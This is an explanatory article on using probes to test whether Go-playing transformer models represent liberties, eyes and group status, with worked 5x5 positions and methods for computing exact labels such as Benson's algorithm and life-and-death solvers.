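# Probing Go-Playing Sequence Models for Liberties, Eyes and Group Status

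## Go, next-move models and probes

A Go-playing sequence model is a neural network that reads a position in the board game Go as a line of symbols and predicts the next move. Researchers build these models from the transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and train them only on examples of play, without giving them the rules or marking positions as good or bad. Probing tests whether a small classifier can recover a fact about the board from the many thousands of numbers a trained network computes for each prediction, such as how many empty points a set of stones touches or whether the stones can still escape capture.

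Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves and found that they could recover the state of the board from its internal activations. Building on this work, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) probed a model of Go life-and-death problems for liberties, eyes and the status of groups, all of which Go players look for.

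Go programs now play at a superhuman level, but Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* that one of them, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled ladders, a capturing pattern that teachers show to novices. Other researchers have beaten KataGo, a leading open-source program, with opponents designed to exploit it. A program can evidently win most games without having every concept that a human would use to explain the wins. Life-and-death problems are a good place to look for such concepts because many have provable answers, which Shih and colleagues argue give an exact standard for interpreting a program.

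### Chains, liberties and capture

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point, a place where two lines of the board cross. A full-size board has 19 lines each way. Each player aims to surround more territory than the other. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture them.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain; diagonal contact does not count. The empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. When the opponent occupies a chain's last liberty, they capture the whole chain and remove it from the board. A chain with one liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next turn. The British Go Association's *How to Play* calls a chain a "string" and uses "group" loosely for several strings of one colour that lie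 close together. For probing, it is more useful to define a group strictly, as one or more chains of one colour that live or die together.

A player may not make a move that leaves their own chain without liberties, unless the move captures opposing stones. The ko rule also forbids a move that would recreate the position left by the player's own previous move, which stops the two sides from capturing and recapturing a single stone forever.

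### Eyes, life and death

Because self-capture is banned, a group can become permanently safe. An eye is an empty space enclosed by one group, which the opponent cannot safely fill. The opponent can still capture a group with only one small eye by filling all its outside liberties and then playing inside the eye. That last move is legal because it captures the group. If the group has two separate eyes, an opposing stone in either one is self-capture while the other stays open, and the opponent cannot fill both in one turn.

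A group is alive if it survives even when the opponent plays first, provided that its owner answers correctly. It is dead if it cannot survive even when its owner plays first. It is unsettled if the outcome depends on who plays first. (There is also seki, a standoff in which opposing groups lack two eyes but neither side can attack without losing its own stones. Both groups then stay on the board.)

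Shih and colleagues call stones "unconditionally alive" if the opponent could not capture them even with an unlimited number of moves in a row. A group around four empty points in a straight line is alive, but not unconditionally, because if the opponent plays on one of the two middle points, the owner has to reply on the other.

### Two positions on a small board

The examples throughout use two positions that differ by one stone. Both are on a 5×5 board, with columns A to E and row 1 at the bottom.

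```
    Position 1            Position 2

5   .  .  .  .  .     5   .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  .  .  .     4   .  .  .  .  .
3   W  W  W  W  .     3   W  W  W  W  .
2   B  B  B  B  W     2   B  B  B  B  W
1   .  B  .  B  W     1   .  .  .  B  W
    A  B  C  D  E         A  B  C  D  E
```

Both are tsumego, local problems in which one side tries to save a group and the other tries to kill it. *Search versus Knowledge for Solving Life and Death Problems in Go* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2005) defines an enclosed problem by a region in which both players must move or pass, a wall of safe attacking stones around it, and a set of crucial stones that the defender tries to save. Here the region is the eight points from A1 to D2, Black defends, and White's six stones are the wall, which we assume is safe. Without that assumption, the lines of play below would not establish the status of Black's group, because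 White's pair on E2 and E1 has only one liberty, E3, and Black could play there to capture the pair and gain liberties.

In position 1, Black's six stones form one chain with two liberties, A1 and C1, which are both eyes. White cannot legally play A1, because a stone there would have no liberties and Black's chain would still have C1. White cannot play C1 either, because Black's chain would still have A1. The chain is unconditionally alive, since White cannot capture it even if Black never replies.

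Position 2 lacks the black stone on B1. Black's five stones have three liberties (A1, B1 and C1), all in a single space, and the group is unsettled.

| First moves in position 2 | What follows | Black's group |
|---|---|---|
| Black B1 | The board is now position 1 | Alive |
| White B1, Black A1 | White C1 takes the last liberty and captures six stones | Captured |
| White B1, Black C1 | White A1 takes the last liberty and captures six stones | Captured |
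| White B1, Black passes | White A1; Black C1 captures two stones; White B1; Black A1 captures one; White B1 captures seven | Captured |
| White A1 or White C1 | Black B1 captures the white stone and leaves two eyes | Alive |

B1 is the key point for both sides. Black cannot live by starting anywhere else. A black stone on A1, for instance, leaves only two points, which is too small a space to divide into two eyes.

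More liberties do not mean more safety. Black could die in position 2 with three liberties but cannot die in position 1 with two. After White plays B1 in position 2, Black's liberties are A1 and C1, the same two points as in position 1, and the boards differ only in the colour of the stone on B1. The group in position 1 is alive and the group in position 2 is dead, even though they have the same number of liberties.

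Counting enclosed points does not work either, because some eyes are false. The note *False eyes and snakes* gives a practical definition: a point is not a proper eye if the opponent can force the group's owner to fill it by putting part of the group in atari. In Position 1, C1 becomes a false eye if a white stone replaces the black one on D2. Black's stone on D1 is then cut off with C1 as its only liberty, so White can capture it by playing C1. The ko rule prevents Black from retaking at once, and White threatens to play A1 and capture the other four stones. If Black fills C1 first to save the stone on D1, the whole chain has A1 as its only liberty, and White captures it by playing there.

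Landman describes the traditional test for a real eye. The group must control all the points next to the eye and enough of the diagonal points: one in the corner, two on the edge, or three in the middle of the board. Black passes the test in position 1, holding B2 for the corner eye and both B2 and D2 for the eye on C1. C1 fails if White holds D2. The test covers only the eye's immediate surroundings, so it is sometimes wrong. An eye that looks false is real if the stones around it connect by a loop elsewhere on the board, and a group can live with two such eyes. An eye, like a group, can also be unsettled. A lesson from the Go server Pandanet shows a point that becomes a real eye if Black plays first and a false one if White does.

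### How a next-move transformer works

Move prediction in Go is older than the transformer. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained convolutional networks to predict experts' moves from the current position alone. Their best networks picked the expert's move 41.1% and 44.4% of the time on two collections of games, and consistently beat the established program GNU Go without searching ahead. In informal experiments, a network also learned to avoid illegal moves almost perfectly. Clark and Storkey inferred from the quality of play that the networks had learned high-level principles of the game. They may be right, but they did not look for those principles inside the networks.

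A GPT-style transformer takes a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In Othello-GPT, each symbol is a move, and the vocabulary has 60 symbols, one for each tile where a player can place a disc. A Go model can instead take a serialized board, in which each symbol marks one point as black, white or empty. A 5×5 board then needs 25 symbols.

The model first replaces each symbol with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds information about the symbol's place in the line. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each vector a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at other places, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. In a GPT-style model, attention uses no information from later places, so the vector at the tenth symbol reflects only the first ten symbols, and only the last vector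 can reflect the whole board. After the last layer, the model turns that final vector into a probability for every possible next move.

The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations for that input, and none of them is labeled. Othello-GPT has eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, so a model of the same size reading a 5×5 Go board would compute 25 × 512 = 12,800 activations in each layer.

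Training begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. For each example, the training procedure takes the probability *p* that the model gave the recorded next move, computes the loss −log *p*, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A model can learn a lot about a game this way. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy but left out all games that began with one particular first move, out of the four possible. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

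Suppose a Go model is given position 2 with Black to play and predicts B1. It could make this same prediction by computing that Black has one eye and that B1 would make two, or by having learned from thousands of problems to choose the middle of three empty points in a row.

### What a probe measures

A probe tests whether a concept can be predicted from a model's activations. The researcher freezes the model's weights, runs it on many positions, and saves the activations from a chosen layer. A separate program labels each position with the concept of interest, for example "alive", "dead" or "unsettled". The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations and measures its accuracy on positions not used in training. A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can pick up more complicated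 relationships.

If the probe scores well, the activations contain enough information to predict the concept, but so does a plain copy of the board. Given the 25 symbols of position 2, anyone who knows the rules can trace Black's chain and count three liberties. If the model's activations only preserve the board, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training examples could learn to count liberties itself and score well, even though the model doesn't compute them. A linear probe is much less able to do this, which is the main reason to prefer it, although even a weighted sum can exploit simple regularities in the positions.

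Li and colleagues fitted probes to a version of Othello-GPT with random weights. The linear probes misjudged only 27 to 29 percent of tiles, while always guessing "empty" gets about half of them wrong. They attribute this to even a random network passing on some information about its input. The evidence of learning is therefore the difference in probe accuracy between the trained and untrained networks, and raw accuracy means little by itself.

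Even a wide margin would not show that the concept influences the moves, because activations can hold information that doesn't affect the prediction. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) fitted linear probes to two Go networks and compared one of the networks with an untrained counterpart. Their paper, *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, describes linear probing as "fundamentally a correlational method". Showing that a model uses what a probe finds takes an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations while the model runs, so that the probe's answer changes, and checks whether the predicted move changes with it.

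## What a serialized board already tells the model

How much a successful probe shows depends on what the model's input already contained. A serialized board gives the position of every stone, whereas a model that receives a move list has to compute those positions from the moves.

### Move lists

Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT only lists of moves, not boards, and each move names a tile but not the disc's colour. Every legal Othello move flips at least one disc, so the colour on a tile can depend on many later moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and concluded that all of them inferred the board from the moves alone.

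In *The Go Transformer*, Ciolino, Kalin and Noever (2020) took GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages, and trained it further on the move lists of 56,638 Go games. A black move and a white reply look like ";B[qd];W[pp]", where the two small letters give the column and row. GPT-2 can generate at most 1,024 tokens (chunks of text) at a time, or about 170 moves, which is too few for many full games. Most of the coherent play lasted only 30 to 50 moves. The model alternated colours, favoured the corners early on as strong players do, and did not play on the same point twice. It could do all of this without tracking the board position. Avoiding repeats only requires checking the earlier text, and after a capture a player may legally play on the same point again. Ciolino and colleagues did not probe the model.

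kenhktsui's *GoFormer* later trained a Go model from scratch on 1.36 million games, with one symbol per move and an extra mark for moves by the eventual winner. The program discards illegal moves the network suggests, so the legality of its games is not evidence of what the network has learned.

Because Go stones never move or change colour, a move list is a complete record of the board until the first capture, and a probe could recover the stones by looking up which points appear in the list and whose turn it was. This lookup fails for captured stones. Suppose that from position 2 White plays B1, Black plays C1 and White plays A1. The last move adds only A1 to the list, but it captures the black stones at A2, B2, C2, D2, D1 and C1. To represent those six points as empty, a model must compute that the stones formed one chain and that A1 was its last liberty. Recovering the stones from a move-list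 model is therefore good evidence of computation at points where a capture has taken place, but weak evidence elsewhere.

Tracking a board this way is hard for transformers even when they are trained directly to do it. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks on 10 million chess games to output the exact position after every move. At about 3 and 8 million parameters (adjustable weights), transformers did far worse than recurrent networks, which update a running summary as each move arrives. The gap mostly closed in larger networks on human games, but a gap remained on games of random legal moves even at the largest size, about 43 million parameters.

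### Serialized boards

A full-size Go board takes 361 symbols, plus one for the side to play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) uses this format for chess positions, with 64 symbols for the squares, row by row, then the side to move, castling rights and move counters. Yang and colleagues also used serialized boards for their life-and-death problems.

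When a model reads a serialized board, the content of B1 is one of the input symbols. A probe that recovers it at that symbol shows only that the network has not erased it. Recovering all the points from the last vector shows a little more, since attention must have carried the information there, but a random network also passes on some of its input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score reachable from simple inputs a floor, and for stones on a serialized board that floor is perfect accuracy.

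Some Go networks receive much more than the stone positions. The network in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) receives separate markings for chains with one, two, and three or more liberties, and for any point forbidden by the ko rule. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes inputs that distinguish eight levels of liberties and mark which moves are legal. A liberty probe on either network could succeed just by recovering the input, whereas a model given only a serialized board must compute liberties to represent them.

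| Concept | What settles it | In position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stone or empty point | One symbol | B1 is empty |
| Side to play | One symbol, if the format includes it | Black or White |
| Empty points next to one stone | Up to four neighbouring points | The stone on A2 touches one, A1 |
| Liberties of a chain | Tracing the chain and counting each adjacent empty point once | Three |
| Eyes | Neighbouring and diagonal points, and how the surrounding stones connect | One undivided space |
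| Group status | Reading moves ahead, unless the shape already settles it | Unsettled |

The model has to learn even which points are neighbours. In a 5×5 board serialized row by row, the points directly above and below A2 are each five places away from it in the sequence, and on a full-size board they would be 19 places away. E5 and A4 are next to each other in the sequence but on opposite sides of the board.

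Adding up the empty neighbours of each stone in a chain can overcount the chain's liberties. In position 2 the sum for the black stones is four, but the chain has three liberties, because C1 touches two stones and is counted twice. In position 1 the same sum is five, and the chain has two liberties. A model that only added up neighbours would rank the two chains in the wrong order.

Tracing a chain is a case of graph connectivity, the problem of deciding which points in a network are connected by a path. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve this problem when no two connected points are more than 3^*L* steps apart, because each layer can triple the distance over which it joins points. Black's chain in position 2 is four steps from end to end, so two layers would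 be enough. Six layers reach 729 steps, more than the number of points on a full-size board. But the simplified transformer is given the links, while a Go model must first work them out from the stones. The simplified transformer also has no causal mask, the restriction that keeps a GPT-style model from using later symbols.

A transformer that is able to trace chains won't necessarily learn to do so in training. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-point chains. The analysis of the simplified model suggests a shortcut in which two points are predicted to be connected if both have many links. Both the ordinary and simplified transformers learned the real method when the training graphs were limited to paths within the model's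 reach. The equivalent shortcut in Go would be to treat two black stones as joined if each has several black neighbours, which would often be right for compact groups.

The regular layout of the board may not help much. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) argues that transformers learn connectivity more easily on grids, where comparing the coordinates of two points shows whether they are connected, than on separate chains. Go stones fill the grid irregularly, so coordinates alone cannot show whether two stones belong to the same chain. Attention seems to help with patterns that stretch across the board. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that adding transformer blocks to an AlphaZero-style network raised its win rate in full-size Go from 53.6% to 60.9%, and that the new network handled ladders and circular groups.

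Group status looks like the hardest case because people determine it by reading moves ahead. But a network can approximate the results without an explicit search. The largest chess model of Ruoss and colleagues, which has 16 layers and learned from a strong chess engine's evaluations, solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required finding the entire sequence of moves.

### What the causal mask hides

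Suppose we write position 2 from the top row down, each row from left to right. A2 is the 16th symbol, and A1, B1 and C1 are the 21st, 22nd and 23rd. Under a causal mask, the activations at A2 depend only on the first 16 symbols in every layer, so they cannot reflect the liberty at A1 or the chain's other two liberties.

Positions 1 and 2 differ only at B1, so their first 21 symbols and the activations at those symbols are identical. A probe that reads the activations at A2 therefore cannot distinguish a chain with two liberties from one with three, or a living group from an unsettled one. It can still beat chance by using what usually lies below such stones in the training positions.

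Reversing the order of the rows does not solve the problem. If the bottom row comes first, the activations at A2 can reflect all three empty points, but they cannot reflect the black stones at B2, C2 and D2, which come later in the sequence and connect A2 to the rest of the chain.

The causal mask is much less of a problem for move lists than for serialized boards. The first ten moves of a game define a complete position, whereas the first ten symbols of a serialized board describe only part of one. The activations at the tenth move can therefore reflect the whole board at that stage, and one game supplies a different position at every move.

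The mask is also optional when the input is a complete board. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess models without one, although they call the design "decoder-only", which usually implies a mask. Anyone interpreting a probe on a serialized board needs to know whether the model had a mask and in what order the points came.

### Where to read the activations

In a masked model, only the last symbol's vector can reflect the whole board, so it is the safest place to read. Li and colleagues read Othello-GPT at the latest move for this reason. With a serialized board, though, this vector would have to hold the liberties of every chain, and predicting the next move doesn't require that if only one chain's liberties affect it. If a probe fails at the last symbol, the model may still have computed the count elsewhere. The researcher also has to specify which chain to measure, for example by training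 a separate probe for each point.

Reading at each point's own symbol avoids that difficulty. A single probe can learn to predict the liberties of whatever chain occupies the point, and a full-size board supplies up to 361 training examples. This works well without a mask, but a mask makes the probe's score depend partly on where the chain comes in the writing order. Lower accuracy toward the top of the board could then be an effect of the format. To keep the mask, a researcher could write the board twice and read at the second copy, where every symbol comes after a complete board.

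Averaging over all the symbols gives a vector of the same size for any board, and may be enough to probe for a property of the whole problem, such as the status of its one contested group. But it obscures where the stones are and makes it easy for a probe to rely on the total numbers of black and white stones. Averaging over the stones of one chain is more precise, but the researcher has to trace the chain first, which is part of the computation that a liberty probe is meant to detect in the model.

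The format can further restrict where to probe. In the Go records of Ciolino and colleagues, a move spans several characters, and partway through it the text does not yet specify where the stone will go. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) faced the same problem in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, where chess moves are written as a starting square and a destination, and they probed only at the symbol that ends a move.

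### What the board leaves out

A single board is not enough to determine whether a ko capture is legal, because legality can depend on an earlier board that the model never receives. Two games can reach the same arrangement of stones with the same side to play, and a recapture may be legal in one and illegal in the other. No probe can predict that difference from a model that reads only the current board. Similarly, in chess, Ruoss and colleagues had to add a workaround because their input lacked the history needed to detect a draw by threefold repetition.

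Adding a symbol for the forbidden point would fix the input for simple ko. Another solution is to avoid the affected positions. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,500 life-and-death problems for testing language models, excludes problems where the correct first move depends on ko.

The stones also do not show which group is in question or which stones are assumed to be safe. The label "unsettled" for position 2 depends on our assumption that White's wall is safe, and a model could learn such a convention only if its training problems followed it consistently.

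A researcher can mark stones as black and white and add a symbol for the side to play, or mark them as the player's own and the opponent's. The own/opponent format leaves the model less to learn, because a position with Black to play and its colour-reversed twin with White to play become the same input. With black and white symbols, the model has to combine each stone's colour with the turn, which it may do internally. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that Othello probes gave different results under the two descriptions of the board. With a causal mask, if the symbol for the side to play comes last, the activations at the individual points cannot distinguish own stones from opposing ones, unless the same colour always moves first.

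### How the training data change what is worth representing

Li and colleagues trained one Othello-GPT on games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The championship model's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, far more often than the random-game model's. The best nonlinear probe misjudged 9.4% of tiles in the championship model and 1.7% in the random-game model. The random-game model had far more training data, which may explain much of the difference. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found the same pattern with another test. A model trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board, while one trained on synthetic games did well.

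One likely reason is that games between good players rarely contain bad moves or illegal ones, so training a model to predict the next move does little to teach it the difference. But random games do not always produce the more reliable model. Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models on both kinds of games and attacked them with an opponent that chose legal moves to provoke illegal replies. Starting from openings in the training data, the strongest attack succeeded 97% of the time against a model trained on 10 million random games and about 39% of the time against one trained on 16 million human games. After 30 random moves by each side, the success rate against the human-game model rose to 86%. That model had seemed more reliable mainly because the games stayed close to positions in its training data.

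The prediction target also matters. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves. The models had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they had learned. In Go, nearly every empty point is a legal move. A model trained on random legal moves needs to detect when a stone would have no liberties, but its predictions don't improve if it also tracks whether a chain has three liberties or four, or whether a group can live. In position 2, White may legally play A1, B1 or C1, so legality doesn't distinguish B1 from the other two.

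Representing group status is more useful to a model trained on whole games between strong players, because good players rarely use moves on groups that are already dead or safe. The signal is indirect, though, because many moves concern territory elsewhere.

Tsumego solutions put life and death at the centre of every example, but a problem normally starts with an unsettled group, because otherwise the side to play would have nothing to achieve. A model trained only on starting positions and correct first moves can therefore do well by finding the key point, without distinguishing unsettled groups from living or dead ones. The later moves of a solution add some settled groups, and wrong first moves with their refutations add more. Bai and colleagues store both for each problem, which would make such a collection better training material than a list of answers.

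## Computing the labels: liberties, eyes and group status

To train and score a probe, a researcher needs a label for every position. A short program can count liberties exactly, but the usual rule for identifying eyes is sometimes wrong. Determining a group's status can require searching several hundred thousand positions, and the answer may depend on the ko rule and on who plays first.

### Liberties

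A flood fill finds the liberties of a chain. The program starts from any stone in the chain, adds each neighbouring stone of the same colour, and repeats this for each added stone until it finds no new ones. It also adds each empty neighbour to a set, which keeps only one copy of each point. The size of the set is the number of liberties. Starting from A2 in position 1, the fill reaches B2, then B1 and C2, then D2, and finally D1. The set contains A1 and C1, so the chain has two liberties.

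Going stone by stone shows where the shortcut of adding up empty neighbours goes wrong.

| Black stone | Empty neighbours in position 1 | Empty neighbours in position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | A1 | A1 |
| B2 | None | B1 |
| C2 | C1 | C1 |
| D2 | None | None |
| D1 | C1 | C1 |
| B1 | A1, C1 | (no stone here) |
| Shortcut sum | 5 | 4 |
| True liberties | 2 | 3 |

For a chain whose set of liberties is *L*, the shortcut gives the sum of *k*(*p*) over *L*, where *k*(*p*) is the number of the chain's stones that touch the point *p*. The true count is the size of *L*. Since *k*(*p*) lies between 1 and 4, the shortcut never undercounts, but it can give up to four times the true count. In position 1, A1 touches two black stones and C1 touches three, so the shortcut gives five instead of two.

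The shortcut gives the right count for both of White's chains because no empty point is counted twice. The four stones on row 3 have five liberties (A4, B4, C4, D4 and E3), and the pair on E2 and E1 has one. The shortcut fails where a chain bends around an empty point, which is also how a chain makes an eye. Life-and-death problems contain many such shapes, so they are useful for distinguishing a real liberty count from the shortcut, which can serve as a baseline.

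The researcher also has to decide how finely to count liberties. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* puts all chains with eight or more liberties in one class. Some pooling makes sense because the difference between 11 liberties and 12 rarely matters, while the difference between one and two decides whether the opponent can capture immediately. The paper's network also takes as input the number of liberties a stone would have after a move. That count might be a better label for a next-move model, since it describes the result of a candidate move.

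### Eyes

The traditional test for an eye takes an empty point whose direct neighbours are all stones of one colour and counts the diagonal points the opponent occupies. One such point makes the eye false in the corner or on the edge, and two make it false away from the edge.

When some diagonal points are empty, the eye's status depends on how many more each side needs. Let *a* be the number the owner still needs to make the eye real, and *b* the number the opponent still needs to make it false. If both sides can safely play on the empty points, the eye is real when *a* < *b*, false when *a* > *b*, and unsettled when *a* = *b*, because then whoever plays first succeeds. For example, an eye on the edge with both diagonal points empty (*a* = 2, *b* = 1) is already false, because the opponent can answer the owner's first move by taking the other point.

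This test is easy to program, but it mislabels some positions. It treats an opposing stone on a diagonal point as permanent even if the eye's owner can capture it, and it rejects eyes that a loop of stones makes real. It also misses larger eye spaces. It finds two eyes in position 1 but none in position 2, because A1, B1 and C1 each have an empty neighbour. Counting enclosed spaces instead gives two eyes in position 1 and one in position 2. Both definitions are reasonable, so a probing result for "number of eyes" is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which one the labels use.

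*A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) defines a living chain as one that takes part in at least two living eyes, and a living eye as one surrounded only by living chains. A program cannot apply these circular definitions to one chain at a time, because whether one chain lives can depend on whether others do.

### Benson's algorithm for unconditional life

David Benson solved this problem in 1976 with an algorithm that starts by treating every chain as alive and removes those that fail. For Black, it works as follows:

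1. List Black's chains and the regions between them. A region is a connected set of points without black stones, though it may contain white ones.
2. Call a region vital to a chain if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that chain. Remove each chain that has fewer than two vital regions.
3. Remove each region that borders a removed chain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining chains are unconditionally alive.

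Two vital regions are enough because each must contain an empty point, so the chain always has at least two liberties (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games*). White cannot fill the last empty point of either region, just as it cannot fill either of two eyes.

In position 1, Black has one chain and there are three regions: A1, C1, and the 17 points outside. A1 and C1 are vital, but the outside region is not because the chain touches none of its empty points. The chain stays because it has two vital regions, and the algorithm stops after one round.

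If a white stone replaces the black one on D2, C1 becomes a false eye. Black then has a chain of four stones and a lone stone on D1. The larger chain passes the first round because A1 and C1 are both vital to it, but the D1 stone drops out because only C1 is vital to it. Step 3 then removes C1 because it borders D1. In the second round the larger chain has only A1 left, so it drops out too, and the algorithm has handled the false eye without checking any diagonals.

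Position 2 shows the algorithm's main limitation. The points A1, B1 and C1 form one vital region, so the algorithm removes Black's chain. It would also remove the chain after White plays B1, when the group is dead, and a group around four empty points in a row, which is alive. "Not unconditionally alive" can therefore mean unsettled, dead or alive. This ambiguity is common, because *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* reports that life without any need to answer threats seldom occurs in games. Even White's wall in the two positions fails the test, so its safety remains an assumption.

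The algorithm also certifies only the stones, not the territory around them. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) points out that the vital test checks only a region's empty points. If Black captures white stones inside the region, some of the points they occupied may not touch Black's chain, and White may be able to play there again. Labeling who owns each point therefore requires a stricter test than labeling which stones are safe.

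### Searching for group status

For all other groups, a program has to read out the moves. It needs two searches, one with each side playing first.

| Defender plays first | Attacker plays first | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Group survives | Group survives | Alive |
| Group survives | Attacker captures it | Unsettled |
| Attacker captures it | Attacker captures it | Dead |

Ignoring ko, the remaining combination, in which the group survives only if the attacker moves first, cannot occur as long as the defender can pass.

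Each search tries to build a solution tree, which contains one good move for the side meant to succeed and an answer to every legal reply. With Black to play in position 2, the tree needs only B1, because Benson's algorithm certifies the result. With White to play, it starts with B1 and must include answers to Black A1, Black C1 and a pass.

On a full-size board, "every legal reply" can mean hundreds of moves, most of them irrelevant. Kishimoto and Müller's solver avoided these by having a person mark the region to search. Relevance-zone search finds the region automatically. When the solver proves a win, it records the zone of points on which the win depends. If the opponent's last move was outside that zone, any other move outside it would also have lost, so the solver can skip them all. In position 1, the zone consists of Black's six stones and the two eyes.

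The solvers that Shih and colleagues studied in 2025 combine this search with a neural network that guides which moves to try first. The network learned from 2.5 million self-play games that started from 2,946 published problems. Its training rewarded living within a small number of moves, since quick wins need smaller proofs. One version of the solver stores results for whole boards, while the other stores them for the pattern of stones inside each zone, so it can reuse a result wherever that pattern appears.

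The test used 106 problems from Cho Chikun's *Life and Death Dictionary*, with five minutes for each. Kishimoto and Müller's program had solved 11. The whole-board version solved 68 and the pattern version 83. The 23 problems that the pattern version did not solve should be labelled unknown, because running out of time does not show that a group is dead. Leaving them out avoids wrong labels but biases the collection toward easier problems, on which a probe might do better.

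The network sometimes badly misjudged positions that the search solved correctly. Some problems depend on *ishi-no-shita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return. In one such problem, the network rated a position at 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1, although Black wins. Shih and colleagues suspect that such patterns were too rare in the training data. Labels from a solver should therefore come from completed proofs, not from the network's estimates.

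Published answers need checking as well. For one problem, the solver found two correct first moves, but the book gives only one. For another, the solver accepted a move that the book marks as a failure because Black lives with less territory. The solver's output matches the book on whether the group can live but differs on which moves are correct.

Bai and colleagues took more care with this in TsuGO. They kept only local problems with a limited set of correct first moves, had experts check the solutions, and compared the solutions with a Go engine's analysis. Each record can list several accepted answers. This is a good approach for a probing dataset, although agreement between experts and an engine is weaker evidence than a proof.

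Their results also show why a researcher shouldn't just use an engine's top move as the answer. With a search of 200 positions per problem, KataGo chose an accepted move in 49% of the easy problems and 43% of the hard ones. When it was limited to four options, the figures rose to 97% and 58%. KataGo was trained to win whole games, so when its choice was not limited, it may often have chosen a move elsewhere on the board.

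### Seki, ko and the side to play

Seki complicates the link between eyes and life, because a group can survive without two eyes. *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (Tsai, Wei and colleagues, 2024) labels seki by running two searches of an enclosed region. In each search, the first player must play inside the region and cannot begin by passing. If the first player loses both searches, the region is labelled a seki. Of the about 3.06 million patterns checked, which covered five to eight points, 8.3% met this condition.

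Running Benson's algorithm before the seki test avoids mislabeling safe groups as seki. In position 1, a forced first move would make Black fill an eye and lose the chain, while White would have no legal move inside, so a naive seki test would label this safe group a seki. Tsai and colleagues note that a match in their database can mean either seki or unconditional life. This is harmless for their purpose, since White wins in both cases, but a probe for eyes would need to separate them.

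Many solvers leave out seki. Shih and colleagues (2021) counted only unconditional life as success and chose problems that do not require seki or ko. Labels from such a solver cannot be used to test whether a model can recognize a group that lives in seki.

If a group's life depends on a ko, its status can depend on the rest of the board, because the player who cannot retake at once must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. The number of these threats varies from game to game. A researcher can label these groups separately or discard them.

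The choice of ko rule can also change who wins and by how much. Positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Kharma and Schintke found that Black can win by 28 points on a 4×7 board under a basic ko rule but by only 12 under positional superko. Their solver takes 16 minutes to solve 5×5 Go, and they have released the code, which makes it practical to compute exact labels for small boards. However, it calculates the score of the whole game, not the status of a chosen group. For position 2, its search would have to include Black's attack on White's pair at E3, which the life-and-death problem excludes by assumption.

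Even a correct status label may not match the information needed to predict the next move. "Unsettled" combines two outcomes, one for each side playing first. A model that receives the side to play could represent only the outcome for that side playing first. Storing both search results is therefore useful, because it lets a researcher probe for the outcome with the current player to move as well as for the three-way status.

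### Ownership forecasts as a softer label

When exact search is too slow, a strong engine can estimate a group's status. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. For each player, the training target is 1 if that player owns the point, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the players share it. Averaging the prediction for a group's owner over the group's stones gives a number close to 1 if KataGo predicts that they will survive and close to 0 if it predicts that the opponent will capture them.

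This gives a label for every group in an ordinary game, including those too complicated to solve. Ownership differs from status, though, because it forecasts whether a group will live rather than whether it can. A player may give up a group that could live in return for a larger gain elsewhere. A forecast near 0.5 is also hard to interpret, because it can reflect an unsettled group, a ko or the engine's uncertainty.

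The engine also makes mistakes. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared it with an exact solver on endgame puzzles. On 22 published problems, KataGo's strong network found a correct move 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% with a search of 100 visits (one visit is one pass through the search). As the limit rose to 102,400 visits, the success rate improved and then fell, and several puzzles remained unsolved even with the largest searches. When KataGo played against the solver from an easier set of winning positions, it kept the win 90.8% of the time.

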